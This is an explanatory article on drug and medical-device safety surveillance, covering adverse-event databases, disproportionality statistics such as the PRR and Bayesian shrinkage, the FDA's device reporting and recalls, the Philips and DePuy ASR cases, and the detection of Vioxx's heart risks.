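Adding these figures would count many cases twice, because national authorities pass their reports on. About 11.1 million reports appear in both VigiBase and FAERS. Even the size of a single database depends on who counts and how. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026) found 32.8 million reports on the new American dashboard the day it opened, without removing any further duplicates.

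### What one report contains

Ball and Dal Pan of the FDA write in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (2022) that a company must file a report with the agency once it has four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse reaction. A pharmacist's note that a woman of 60 ruptured a tendon while taking a certain antibiotic would be enough. A good report adds the dose, the dates, the patient's other medicines and illnesses, and a written account of what happened.

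Staff translate each reaction into a standard term, so that computers can count "ruptured tendon" and "tendon tear" together. The written account is harder to process but often more valuable, because it may show whether the reaction began before the treatment or had another likely cause. Reports are often incomplete. Lakhan found that 38.5% of American reports lacked the patient's age, and Panajotovikj and Mestres found that only 5.8% of VigiBase reports included the patient's weight.

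Most American reports come through manufacturers, which must by law pass on what they learn from doctors, patients, studies and journals. They send the FDA nearly two million a year, and the public sends several hundred thousand more directly. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, consumers account for 53% of reports in the FDA's database, FAERS, but only 7% in Japan's, where physicians supply 70%.

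Experts still have to judge whether the drug caused the reaction, and they often disagree. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes an FDA exercise in which three reviewers judged the same reports. All three agreed on only 61% of the reports, even when the researchers combined "certain", "probable" and "possible" into one category and "unlikely" and "unassessable" into another.

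### How a pile of reports becomes a signal

A few reports of a harm as unusual as phocomelia are enough to make a careful reader suspicious. Most harms are more ordinary, and no staff could look for all of them in the reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 reaction terms in the databases they compared, which makes about 208 million possible drug-reaction pairs. Around the end of the 1990s, statisticians began to develop ways for computers to pick out the pairs that a person should review.

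These methods, known as disproportionality analysis, test whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all other drugs. The computer sorts every report in the database into one of four groups. Here is an invented example.

| | Reports naming the reaction | Reports not naming it | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 20 | b = 980 | a + b = 1,000 |
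| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 99,900 | c + d = 100,000 |

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events* defines as:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The reaction appears in 20 of the drug's 1,000 reports, or 2%, and in 100 of the 100,000 reports on other drugs, or 0.1%. Dividing 2% by 0.1% gives a PRR of 20. If the drug had nothing to do with the reaction, and people reported problems with it the same way they did for other drugs, the PRR should be close to 1.

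Analysts set a threshold to decide which pairs to investigate. One common rule, applied in *Real-world safety of Symdeko*, a study of a cystic fibrosis drug, requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the drug and reaction were unrelated, and is about 300 in the example. Panajotovikj and Mestres instead require at least five reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. The example passes this test too, with an interval from about 12 to 32.

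Underreporting distorts the ratio only when it is uneven, which is a great practical advantage. If doctors report only one case in ten, whatever the drug or reaction, all four counts shrink to a tenth of their true size and the PRR is still 20.

### The problem of small counts

A rarely used drug might have only ten reports, one of which names the same reaction. That is 10% of its reports, so its PRR is 100, five times as high as in the first example. If each report has a 1 in 1,000 probability of naming the reaction by chance, about 1% of drugs with ten reports will have at least one that does. Across millions of drug-reaction pairs, many of the top entries in a list ranked by PRR would be coincidences.

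Requiring three reports removes the worst of these but still gives three reports almost as much weight as three hundred. Bayesian methods are more gradual. They start from an assumption, called a prior, that most drugs have no special connection with most reactions, and move away from it only as far as the number of reports justifies. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls ratios based on few reports back towards 1.

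The calculation starts from the number of reports one would expect if drug and reaction were unrelated. In the first example, 120 of all 101,000 reports name the reaction, so a drug with 1,000 reports should have about 1.2 of them. It has 20, or nearly 17 times as many. The rarely used drug should have about 0.01 and has 1, or about 100 times as many. One simple form of shrinkage adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number before dividing:

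| | Observed | Expected | Plain ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug with 1,000 reports | 20 | 1.2 | 17 | 20.5/1.7 ≈ 12 |
| Drug with 10 reports | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.5/0.51 ≈ 3 |

The half-report hardly matters to the first drug, but it cuts the second drug's ratio from 100 to 3 and reverses their order.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed one of the two best-known methods of this kind, the Bayesian confidence propagation neural network (BCPNN). It expresses the result as a logarithm, so zero means as many reports as expected and each additional point means the number doubles. The other method, the gamma Poisson shrinker, estimates its prior from the whole database instead of fixing it in advance. The prior describes how widely the ratios of reported to expected counts vary, and the method uses it to adjust each ratio. Its score, the empirical Bayes geometric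 mean (EBGM), is an average of the plausible values of the true ratio.

Shrinkage suppresses false alarms but also delays some true ones, because the first report of a real and dangerous reaction cannot be told apart statistically from a coincidence. For very unusual injuries, a doctor who reads the reports may still be faster; Lenz recognized that something was wrong without calculating a ratio.

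### What the ratios cannot show

The PRR compares reports with other reports, not with the number of users, so a PRR of 20 does not mean that the drug makes the reaction 20 times as likely. The 20 cases in the example might come from 10,000 users, a rate of 1 in 500, or from 10 million, a rate of 1 in 500,000, and the PRR would be the same. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* therefore warns against comparing these scores with the risks that researchers estimate by following groups of patients.

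For the same reason, a low ratio does not show that a drug is safe. If a drug caused every kind of reaction ten times as often as its competitors, each reaction would still make up a normal share of the drug's reports, and every PRR would be 1. Raw totals don't help either. The anti-inflammatory drug Humira heads Lakhan's list with 662,612 reports, but Lakhan cautions against reading such counts as a measure of risk.

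Reports about other drugs can also hide a signal, an effect known as masking. Suppose that in the first example people send in 1,900 more reports of the reaction, all about a different drug. The comparison group then has 2,000 such reports out of 101,900, or nearly 2%, and the first drug's PRR falls from 20 to about 1. Its signal disappears even though nothing about the drug has changed. COVID-19 vaccination created this kind of problem on a large scale. Reports mentioning those vaccines make up 13.9% of VigiBase and 57.8% of the American vaccine database, and Panajotovikj and Mestres left them out when they calculated signals.

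Publicity has the opposite effect on the drug that attracts it. If news coverage leads doctors to report three times as many cases of the suspected reaction, the count in the example rises from 20 to 60 and the PRR from 20 to 58, even though no more patients have been harmed. British reporting increased in the mid-1970s after the withdrawal of practolol, a heart drug that had damaged patients' eyes and skin, though doctors also began to receive a safety bulletin and a printed reminder at about the same time. Reporting rose again in 2000, when Britain vaccinated children against meningitis C. Lawsuits can also add reports, and lawyers account for 2.5% of those in FAERS. A rise in the ratio is therefore weaker evidence of harm when it follows a news story.

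Even an accurate ratio would not prove that the drug caused the event. People who take a heart drug are more likely than others to have heart attacks because they already have heart disease. The computer can find the pair, but someone must then read the cases, rule out duplicates and other explanations, and look for evidence outside the database.

### DES and the harm that came twenty years later

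All these methods depend on somebody suspecting a drug and reporting it. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, to pregnant women in the hope of preventing miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer, but not until their teens or early twenties, so doctors had almost no reason to suspect the drug.

A doctor who saw one of these patients in the 1960s might have carefully reviewed every medicine she had used and found no cause, because it was her mother who had taken DES. The mother had taken it about two decades earlier, perhaps in another town and under a doctor who had since retired. Dunlop's letter asked doctors to report conditions that might result from a patient's own treatment, so a database of these reports could not have connected a daughter's cancer with her mother's prescription.

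According to the James Lind Library, a patient's mother suggested that her daughter's tumour might have come from the DES the mother had taken during pregnancy. Doctors in Boston, who had seen several such cases in a few years, followed up the idea. In 1971 they published a comparison of eight young patients with 32 women of similar age who did not have the cancer. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the other 32 mothers had. Later that year the FDA warned doctors not to prescribe DES during pregnancy, but this was too late to help daughters who had already been exposed.

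As with thalidomide, the injury's rarity helped. The cancer normally affects much older women, so even a handful of young patients stood out.

In both episodes, something a mother told a doctor pointed to the drug. The Yellow Card scheme still refused reports from patients, and an official working party endorsed that policy in 1983. Britain began accepting patients' reports in 2005.

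## Medical-device reports and recalls, 1976 to 2026

Medical devices range from bandages and surgical staplers to pacemakers, ventilators and diagnostic software. They can cause harm in ways that drugs cannot, such as when an artificial joint wears out, a program crashes, or a surgeon fits a sound implant badly. Until 1976, the FDA could generally act against a dangerous device only once it was on sale. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 let the agency review devices before they were sold, but Congress set a much lower standard for most devices than for drugs.

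The amendments sorted devices into three classes by risk. Manufacturers of class III devices, the riskiest, such as replacement heart valves, must normally present evidence that the device is safe and effective. For most class II devices, the manufacturer only has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. This procedure, called 510(k) clearance after a section of the law, rarely involves a clinical trial. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) that most class I devices and some class II devices are exempt from 510(k) clearance.

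Clearance by similarity lets companies make small changes to a familiar product without running a new trial each time. But the FDA may have cleared the earlier device by comparing it with a still older one, and a chain of small changes can end in a product quite unlike anything doctors have tested in patients. Resemblance to a device with a good record is some evidence, so the think tank CEPR goes too far when it complains that the agency clears most devices "without evidence they are safe or effective". That evidence is weak for a new material or shape, though, and surveillance after release has to make up for the missing tests.

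### Who must report

The FDA issued its first device-reporting rule in September 1984, according to the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005). The rule covered manufacturers and importers, who often know only what their customers tell them. In 1990 Congress extended the duty to report to "user facilities", meaning hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices. The table gives the current rules from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Each deadline runs from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event.

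| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Dangerous malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
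| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

A manufacturer must report harm that its device "may have caused or contributed to," even without proof that the device was to blame. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, so the rules cover some near misses. Hospitals do not have to report near misses, such as when a nurse notices a failing pump and replaces it in time.

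Manufacturers do most of the sorting. They must assess every complaint, written or spoken, and decide whether the law requires a report. An outsider may learn of a wrong decision only by inspecting the files. GAO describes a warming blanket, used for patients with hypothermia, that sometimes overheated and burned their skin. The manufacturer had not reported the burns, and the FDA learned of them only when an investigator visited in 2023.

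The FDA publishes edited versions of the reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Officials told GAO that the agency receives and reviews 2 to 4 million reports a year. Like the drug databases, MAUDE does not show how many people used a device without trouble, and many reports are filed late or not at all.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, gives manufacturers less time. They must tell a national authority of a serious incident within 15 days, of a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health within 10 days, and of a serious threat to public health within two days. They must also report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, to catch harms hidden among common events. Hospitals' reporting duties vary by member state.

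### The reports that MAUDE left out

For about two decades, MAUDE omitted millions of reports that the FDA had received. In the 1990s, about 15 people had to review the thousands of injury and malfunction reports that arrived each month, many of which described familiar problems. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, calls reading them one by one "mind-numbing". The agency began letting some companies send a periodic spreadsheet instead, so that reviewers could look for new problems and sudden increases. Deaths still required individual reports, with limited exceptions. *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019) dates this "alternative summary reporting" from 1997, and the trade publication MedTech Dive reports 108 exemptions from individual reporting.

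The spreadsheets saved work, but they did not go into MAUDE, and few people outside the FDA knew they existed. Robert Califf, who ran the agency from 2016 to 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme. After a stapler locked up while he was helping to remove an appendix, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 companies filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions went into the hidden database.

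The gap also distorted comparisons between brands. Medtronic, described as the market leader in staplers, used the exemption, while Ethicon, its main competitor, said it had not. A hospital that compared the two in MAUDE could easily have concluded that Medtronic's staplers failed less often. Ending an exemption could make a device seem suddenly dangerous to anyone searching MAUDE for signals. Medtronic's public reports about staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, when the company could no longer use the exemption.

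The FDA defended the programme as a more efficient way to review well-understood problems, with no loss of quality. The staplers are evidence against this, because the agency had been receiving the stapler reports all along but began a review of stapler safety only after KFF Health News published its investigation in March 2019. It later moved staplers into a higher risk class. In June 2019 it ended the programme and released the old reports. KFF Health News counted 5.7 million of them, and ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, counted more than 6 million. Nearly half a million concerned breast implants, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. Companies may still summarise certain malfunctions each quarter, but they must now file the summaries publicly.

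### How a recall works

A recall can be a correction or a removal. In a correction, the manufacturer repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects the device where it is, or changes its instructions. A faulty insulin pump might need only new software, which is a correction, or the manufacturer might have to collect the pump, which is a removal.

The manufacturer must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting a correction or removal meant to reduce a risk to health. The agency then assigns the recall a class. Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so class I covers the most dangerous recalls and the least dangerous devices. GAO counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

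| Recall class | Danger | Example | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Blood pumps whose catheters pierced the wall of the heart | 350 |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Artificial joints in defective bags that let them oxidise and wear faster | 3,468 |
| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuits with the wrong expiry date on the packaging | 116 |

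Manufacturers started every one of these recalls. They had found the problem themselves in 96% of cases, and the FDA had pointed it out in nearly all the rest. The FDA has been able to order recalls since 1990, but companies almost always act first, and the agency has ordered only four, most recently in 1992. Before ordering a recall, it must find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, order the company to stop distribution and warn users, and offer the company a hearing.

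A company that acts first also keeps control of the recall plan. The FDA can recommend changes to a voluntary recall but cannot insist on them. In one case, the FDA wanted a manufacturer to remove a device, but the company proposed rewriting the instructions instead. It gave way after emails and several conference calls. In another case, a company refused to announce a recall to the press. The FDA can issue its own warning when this happens, but doctors may then receive differing accounts of the same danger.

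A correction can also be too weak. In 2022 the manufacturer of a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway responded to the risk by giving users new advice. It did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after 77 complaints over four years, some involving brain injury or death.

Manufacturers can check that a recall has worked by asking hospitals and other customers whether they received the notice and acted on it, but they are required to do this only when the FDA orders the recall. The manufacturer declares the recall complete when it has recovered every device it could reasonably expect to recover, or finished every repair. The FDA can make its own checks by telephone or in person before it formally terminates the recall. Its officials told GAO that they often skip these checks, and the manufacturers' progress reports, because the agency has too few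 staff.

The FDA is supposed to terminate a recall within three months of its completion. GAO allowed 90 business days, which is more than four months, and found that the FDA still took longer in 74% of cases. For class I recalls, the average time from start to termination was 632 business days, or about two and a half years. This average leaves out the slowest recalls, because it covers only the 98 class I recalls, out of 350, that the agency had terminated. A late termination does not always mean that patients are in danger, since sometimes the company fixed the devices long ago and only the paperwork is outstanding. However, neither patients nor doctors can tell whether the devices have been fixed.

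Since November 2024, the FDA has issued "early alerts" about some potentially dangerous recalls before classifying them. It issued one alert three business days after the recall began, whereas classifying a class I recall took 32 business days on average in 2024. But a federal hiring freeze in 2025 stopped the FDA from filling three new recall posts. GAO recommended that the health department determine how many staff the FDA needs and whether the agency should have power over voluntary recall plans. The department accepted the first recommendation and said it would consider the second.

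### Philips breathing machines

Philips Respironics makes ventilators and CPAP machines, which blow air through a mask to keep a sleeper's airway open. The company lined them with polyester polyurethane foam to make them quieter. The foam can break down in hot, humid conditions, and the user may inhale or swallow black particles or breathe in harmful chemicals.

FDA investigators examined the company's records between August and November 2021. Their inspection report lists observations and is not a final ruling, but it quotes the company's emails and tests. In 2015 customers complained that foam in Trilogy ventilators was crumbling, and by November of that year another Philips company had begun replacing the foam as routine maintenance. A laboratory report in August 2016 found that this kind of foam had poor resistance to combined heat and humidity. In 2018 Philips Respironics opened an inquiry,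 counted 17 cases, rated harm as unlikely and closed it after ten weeks. The company decided to keep the foam and introduced a maintenance procedure for the ventilators. MedTech Dive reports that it did not disclose this procedure to the FDA. The inquiry did not cover the CPAP machines, many of which contained the same material.

By January 2021, laboratory tests had found that the degraded foam could damage cells and cause mutations. Philips told the FDA in April that it planned to act, and on 14 June it announced a recall of 15 million devices worldwide. In a 2023 statement, Philips said it had handled the earlier complaints case by case and recognised their potential significance in early 2021. The problem was missed for years because each complaint concerned one dirty machine, and nobody added up the complaints across all the products that shared the foam.

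The number of complaints depends on how they are counted. The investigators searched Philips' files back to 2008 for words such as "particles", "debris" and "black", and found more than 222,000 complaints. Most of these probably had nothing to do with the foam. Philips' review confirmed 1,254 complaints received between 2014 and April 2021, 110 of them before 2018. The figure of 1,254 is the better estimate, although the review left out seven of the 17 cases the company had counted in 2018. Philips also searched MAUDE and found three reports on the ventilators, even though at least 14 of those 17 cases had led to reports.

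According to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*, Philips submitted only 30 reports that it linked to the foam between 2011 and April 2021, none involving an injury. These were too few to reveal the problem before the recall. Over the next two and a half years, the agency received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 reports of deaths. The recall had given people a reason to report any cancer, cough or headache, and the reports were too many and too varied to show how many of these the foam caused.

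Philips was also slow to correct the problem. It expected to repair or replace the machines in about a year. In March 2022 the FDA ordered it to notify users properly, because its efforts so far had been inadequate. Some patients could not safely stop using a recalled machine while they waited, and the United States was short of replacements until 2023. In some repaired ventilators, the new foam could come loose and block the air inlet. Some reworked CPAP machines had the wrong serial numbers, which could make them deliver another patient's prescription. According to the FDA, a court approved a settlement in April 2024, almost three years after the recall, requiring Philips to follow an agreed plan to repair or replace the devices, or partly refund some of them.

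### The DePuy ASR hip

A company can ask users to return a recalled breathing machine. When it recalls an implant, it can collect the unused stock, but implants already in patients stay there until a surgeon removes them. This second operation, called a revision, can cause serious complications or death, so surgeons often prefer to monitor an implant that seems to be working. When a recall is delayed, more patients receive the implant, and the recall cannot fully protect them.

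DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, sold two versions of its ASR hip implant. The total hip replaced the top of the thighbone, while the resurfacing version capped it. In both, metal moved against metal, shedding particles of cobalt and chromium that could damage the surrounding muscle and bone. The FDA cleared the total hip by comparing it with earlier implants, but required a clinical trial of the resurfacing version, which never reached the American market. Australia approved the two versions in 2004 and 2005, relying on an assessment by a European body.

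Australia also had a national joint registry, which recorded hip and knee replacements and any later revisions. The Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, from a Senate inquiry, reconstructs what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | The registry reports more revisions than usual for the resurfacing hip, but too few to meet its threshold |
| September 2007 | The registry tells the regulator that the resurfacing hip has crossed the threshold; DePuy proposes extra training for surgeons |
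| September 2008 | The registry reports that the total hip has crossed it too |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both versions in Australia |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide |

By the end of 2009 more than 5,500 Australians had received the hips, 4,410 of them the total version and 1,167 the resurfacing version, according to *What is happening with hip replacement?*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. Worldwide, the number was about 93,000. DePuy attributed the global recall to new figures from the registry for England and Wales, which showed that about 12% of the resurfacing hips and 13% of the total hips had needed revision within five years.

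A registry counts everyone who received each implant, so it can compare rates, as other active surveillance can. Suppose that 4% of ordinary hips need revision within five years, compared with 12% of hips of a bad model. A surgeon who has fitted 25 of the bad hips would expect three revisions instead of one. But about one in 13 surgeons who fitted 25 ordinary hips would also see three or more, so this surgeon has little reason to suspect the implant. Among 1,000 patients in a registry, the ordinary hip would lead to about 40 revisions and the bad model about 120, a difference far too large for chance to explain.

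Complaint files lack this comparison. They also depend on someone blaming the device, and hip pain can have other causes, such as a back problem or a surgical error. One recipient complained of thigh and groin pain for two years, and his surgeon attributed it to his lower back. The Australian regulator eventually received 401 reports about the ASR from Johnson & Johnson, but only 69 arrived before the withdrawal. That was little more than 1% of the 5,500 implants, which would not have looked alarming. The registry's 2010 report gave five-year revision rates of 7.8% for the total hip and 10.9% for resurfacing. Part of the gap arises because many of the hips had not yet been in place for five years, but the complaints would still have made the ASR look far safer than it was.

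In Australia, the correction delay was the greater failure. The withdrawal came 27 months after the registry's formal warning, and the worldwide recall came nearly three years after it. The regulator's expert group thought the resurfacing hip might be failing just because it was difficult to fit, and accepted DePuy's training plan. This was a reasonable guess, because a registry can show that a hip is failing without showing why. The group did not meet between June 2008 and December 2009, while the regulator reviewed its procedures, including whether they were fair to manufacturers. One woman received a resurfacing hip in November 2008, more than a year after the registry's warning.

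There are reasons not to withdraw every implant that a registry flags. By the time of the inquiry, the Australian registry had flagged 76 implants and the regulator had withdrawn 15 of them. One of the regulator's officials argued that many of the others were still useful. But seven of the 16 hip implants flagged in 2010 had also been flagged the year before and were still in use.

Johnson & Johnson also argued to the inquiry that some problems with complex devices appear only after wide use, so surveillance matters more than stricter review before release. A patient replied that this approach lets manufacturers sell untested devices and leaves patients to take the risk. The company was right that a short trial could have missed revisions that accumulated over five years, but its argument holds only if someone acts promptly on surveillance findings and tells the people affected. The Australian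 regulator did not know who had the implants, so it relied on surgeons to tell patients. Some patients first learned from a television programme that their hip implant might be making them ill.

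## Vioxx and the turn to searching medical records, 1999 to 2026

Vioxx, Merck's brand of the painkiller rofecoxib, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but no registry like Australia's for joint implants counted the patients who took it. Over 80 million people worldwide took the drug, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

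Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as naproxen and ibuprofen, block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling. Blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, but also makes blood less likely to clot. Vioxx mainly blocked COX-2, so Merck expected it to spare the stomach. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

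### The VIGOR trial

A few months before the approval, Merck had begun a large trial, VIGOR, to test whether Vioxx really was easier on the stomach. Doctors gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or twice the highest dose of Vioxx approved for long-term use, and followed them for a median of nine months. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published the results in November 2000, in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, but gave heart attacks only as percentages. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen later supplied the counts in *Expression of Concern* (2005).

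| | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,047 | 4,029 |
| Confirmed ulcers, bleeding and other serious stomach events | 56 | 121 |
| Heart attacks behind the published percentages | 17 | 4 |
| Heart attacks including three left out of the article | 20 | 4 |

The trial could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, because nobody in it took a placebo. Bombardier and colleagues described the difference as a reduction in heart attacks with naproxen. This was plausible, since naproxen hinders clotting, and the trial's designers had foreseen that it might protect the heart. But to explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. Low-dose aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents perhaps a third. If naproxen worked as well as aspirin, its group would have had six heart attacks without it instead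 of four, still far fewer than the 20 in the Vioxx group.

The three missing heart attacks caused a scandal in 2005. Curfman and colleagues, editors of the journal that had printed the article, reported that at least two of its authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Merck replied that the heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. The omission made the risk look only slightly smaller, lowering the ratio between the groups from 5 to 4.25. The naproxen explanation did more to delay action. The FDA published all 20 cases in February 2001, but regulators still did not treat the question as settled.

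Fourteen months later, on 11 April 2002, the FDA had Merck add precautions about heart risks to the instructions for Vioxx. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *Failing the Public Health*, called this the agency's only significant action. Scientists had urged the FDA to seek another safety trial, but it did not.

### What the medical records showed

Some researchers looked for an answer in records that insurers and health services already held. By early 2004, two American studies had linked Vioxx doses above 25 mg a day to more heart disease. Another study found no increase, but it had not examined high doses separately. Of six studies of naproxen, three found that it protected the heart and three did not.

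David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues ran a case-control study using the records of Kaiser Permanente, which provides insurance and medical care to about 6 million Californians. Among 1.4 million members who had filled a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001, they found 8,143 who had then had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. They matched each of these cases with up to four controls, who were members of the same age, sex and region without such an event. They then checked which painkiller, if any, each person had been taking on the date of the heart attack or death. If a drug causes heart attacks, a larger share of the cases than of the controls should have been taking it.

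Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx users were 1.59 times as likely to have serious heart disease as users of celecoxib, a rival COX-2 inhibitor. At doses above 25 mg the ratio was 3.58, but this estimate was based on only ten cases and eight controls. Naproxen gave no protection. The records did not reliably show who smoked or took aspirin, so the researchers telephoned 817 of the controls and found no important differences between users of different painkillers.

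This was good evidence against the naproxen explanation, but it came too late to influence Merck's decision to withdraw Vioxx on 30 September 2004. The FDA posted a preliminary version that November.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck withdrew Vioxx because of a trial designed to find a new use for it. The APPROVe trial, reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005), tested whether the drug could stop growths called polyps from recurring in the bowel. Patients with polyps do not need a painkiller, so half of the 2,586 participants could take a placebo for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots affected 46 people on Vioxx (1.50 per 100 people a year) and 26 on the placebo (0.78), so the drug nearly doubled the risk. A safety monitoring committee recommended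 stopping the trial two months early.

The harm from Vioxx probably began early in treatment, but it was hard to see because heart attacks are common. Bresalier and colleagues found that the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months and diverged only afterwards. If the risk had begun that late, shorter trials could not have caught it. But the researchers had chosen the 18-month division after seeing the data, and had too few early events to rule out a difference. The trial's final report, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included at least a year of follow-up after treatment stopped for most participants, and found that the ratio of risks had not changed much over time. VIGOR had found an excess risk within nine months, and in the Kaiser records patients on Vioxx who fell ill had been taking it for less than four months on average.

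A placebo trial needs about 74 events to have an 80% chance of detecting a near-doubling of risk, and APPROVe had 72. At the rates in APPROVe, a trial with as many patients as VIGOR would have reached 74 events in about ten months if the risk was raised from the start. Such a trial could not have enrolled people with severe arthritis, because they need pain relief, but APPROVe showed that other volunteers were available.

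Researchers still disagree about whether the evidence was already sufficient. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) combined the earlier trials in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*. Their results, reprinted in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, show about 2.2 times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on all comparison treatments together. The ratio was 2.9 against naproxen and 1.04 against placebo, but the placebo figure had a margin of error from 0.34 to 3.12, so both Merck's defenders and its critics could cite it.

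A later analysis led by Ross pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials and counted deaths from any cause as well as clots. It found a trend towards harm by December 2000 that became statistically significant in June 2001, according to HealthDay. All the researchers had worked as consultants for people suing Merck, and the company told MDedge that their methods were flawed. Even by Merck's interpretation, the evidence in 2001 was uncertain enough, and the drug popular enough, to justify a trial designed to settle whether Vioxx was harmful.

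### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham and colleagues also estimated how many Americans had suffered serious heart disease because of Vioxx. They multiplied the time people had spent taking the drug by the normal rate of heart attacks and by the extra risk. American pharmacies had filled 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. The researchers took the relative risks from Merck's own trials, 5 for high doses and 2 for standard ones, and the normal rates from two earlier studies. The table reproduces their result, assuming that a prescription lasted 25 days on average.

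| | Standard dose | High dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of use by all patients together | 6.0 million | 1.3 million | 7.3 million |
| Extra risk, as a multiple of the normal rate | 1 | 4 | |
| Extra cases if the normal rate is 7.9 per 1,000 a year | 47,600 | 40,600 | 88,200 |
| Extra cases if it is 12.4 per 1,000 a year | 74,700 | 63,800 | 138,500 |

The published estimate was 88,000 to 140,000 cases, many of them probably fatal. Nearly half came from high doses. The relative risk of 5 used for those doses was based on the 24 heart attacks in the VIGOR trial, and the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.7 to 20. Using the ratios from the Kaiser records instead, 1.47 for standard doses and 3.58 for high ones, gives about 49,000 to 76,000 cases. The true number is very uncertain, but it was probably in the tens of thousands.

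### Why reports did poorly

Suppose a doctor had 50 patients like those in APPROVe. One of them would have a heart attack, stroke or similar event about every two and a half years without Vioxx, and about every 16 months with it. No doctor could notice that difference, and each event would have a more obvious explanation, such as age, smoking or high blood pressure. In *The Tell-Tale Heart* (2007), Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a clinician in those years would have linked a heart attack to Vioxx and reported it.

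In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) searched VigiBase, the WHO's database of suspected side effects, for heart attacks in which the reporter suspected Vioxx. The first report arrived in late 2003, more than four years after the launch. Disproportionality analysis of the reports produced a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports. In 93% of them, the heart attack had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported it only after the news gave them a reason to suspect the drug.

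Patadia and colleagues then searched seven European databases of medical records, covering 30 million people, and found a strong association from the third quarter of 2000. Their method did not correct for other differences between patients, and Vioxx users may have been older or sicker than everyone else. Getting access to the records would also have taken six months to a year. Patadia and colleagues knew which drug and which harm to look for, whereas someone screening thousands of drugs in 2000 would have had to pick this association out from many false ones.

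Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British family doctors' records and repeated their analysis with the data available at the end of each year after the launch. They detected the risk after three years with a case-control comparison and after two with a "case-crossover" comparison, which checks whether patients were more likely to be taking Vioxx just before they fell ill than at earlier times. Because the case-crossover method compares people with themselves, it removes the effect of lasting differences such as sex or inherited risk. But when use of a drug is growing, patients are more likely to be taking it later than earlier, whether or not it harms them. This probably inflated the two-year estimate, which was a nearly fourfold risk, compared with 1.83-fold over the whole period.

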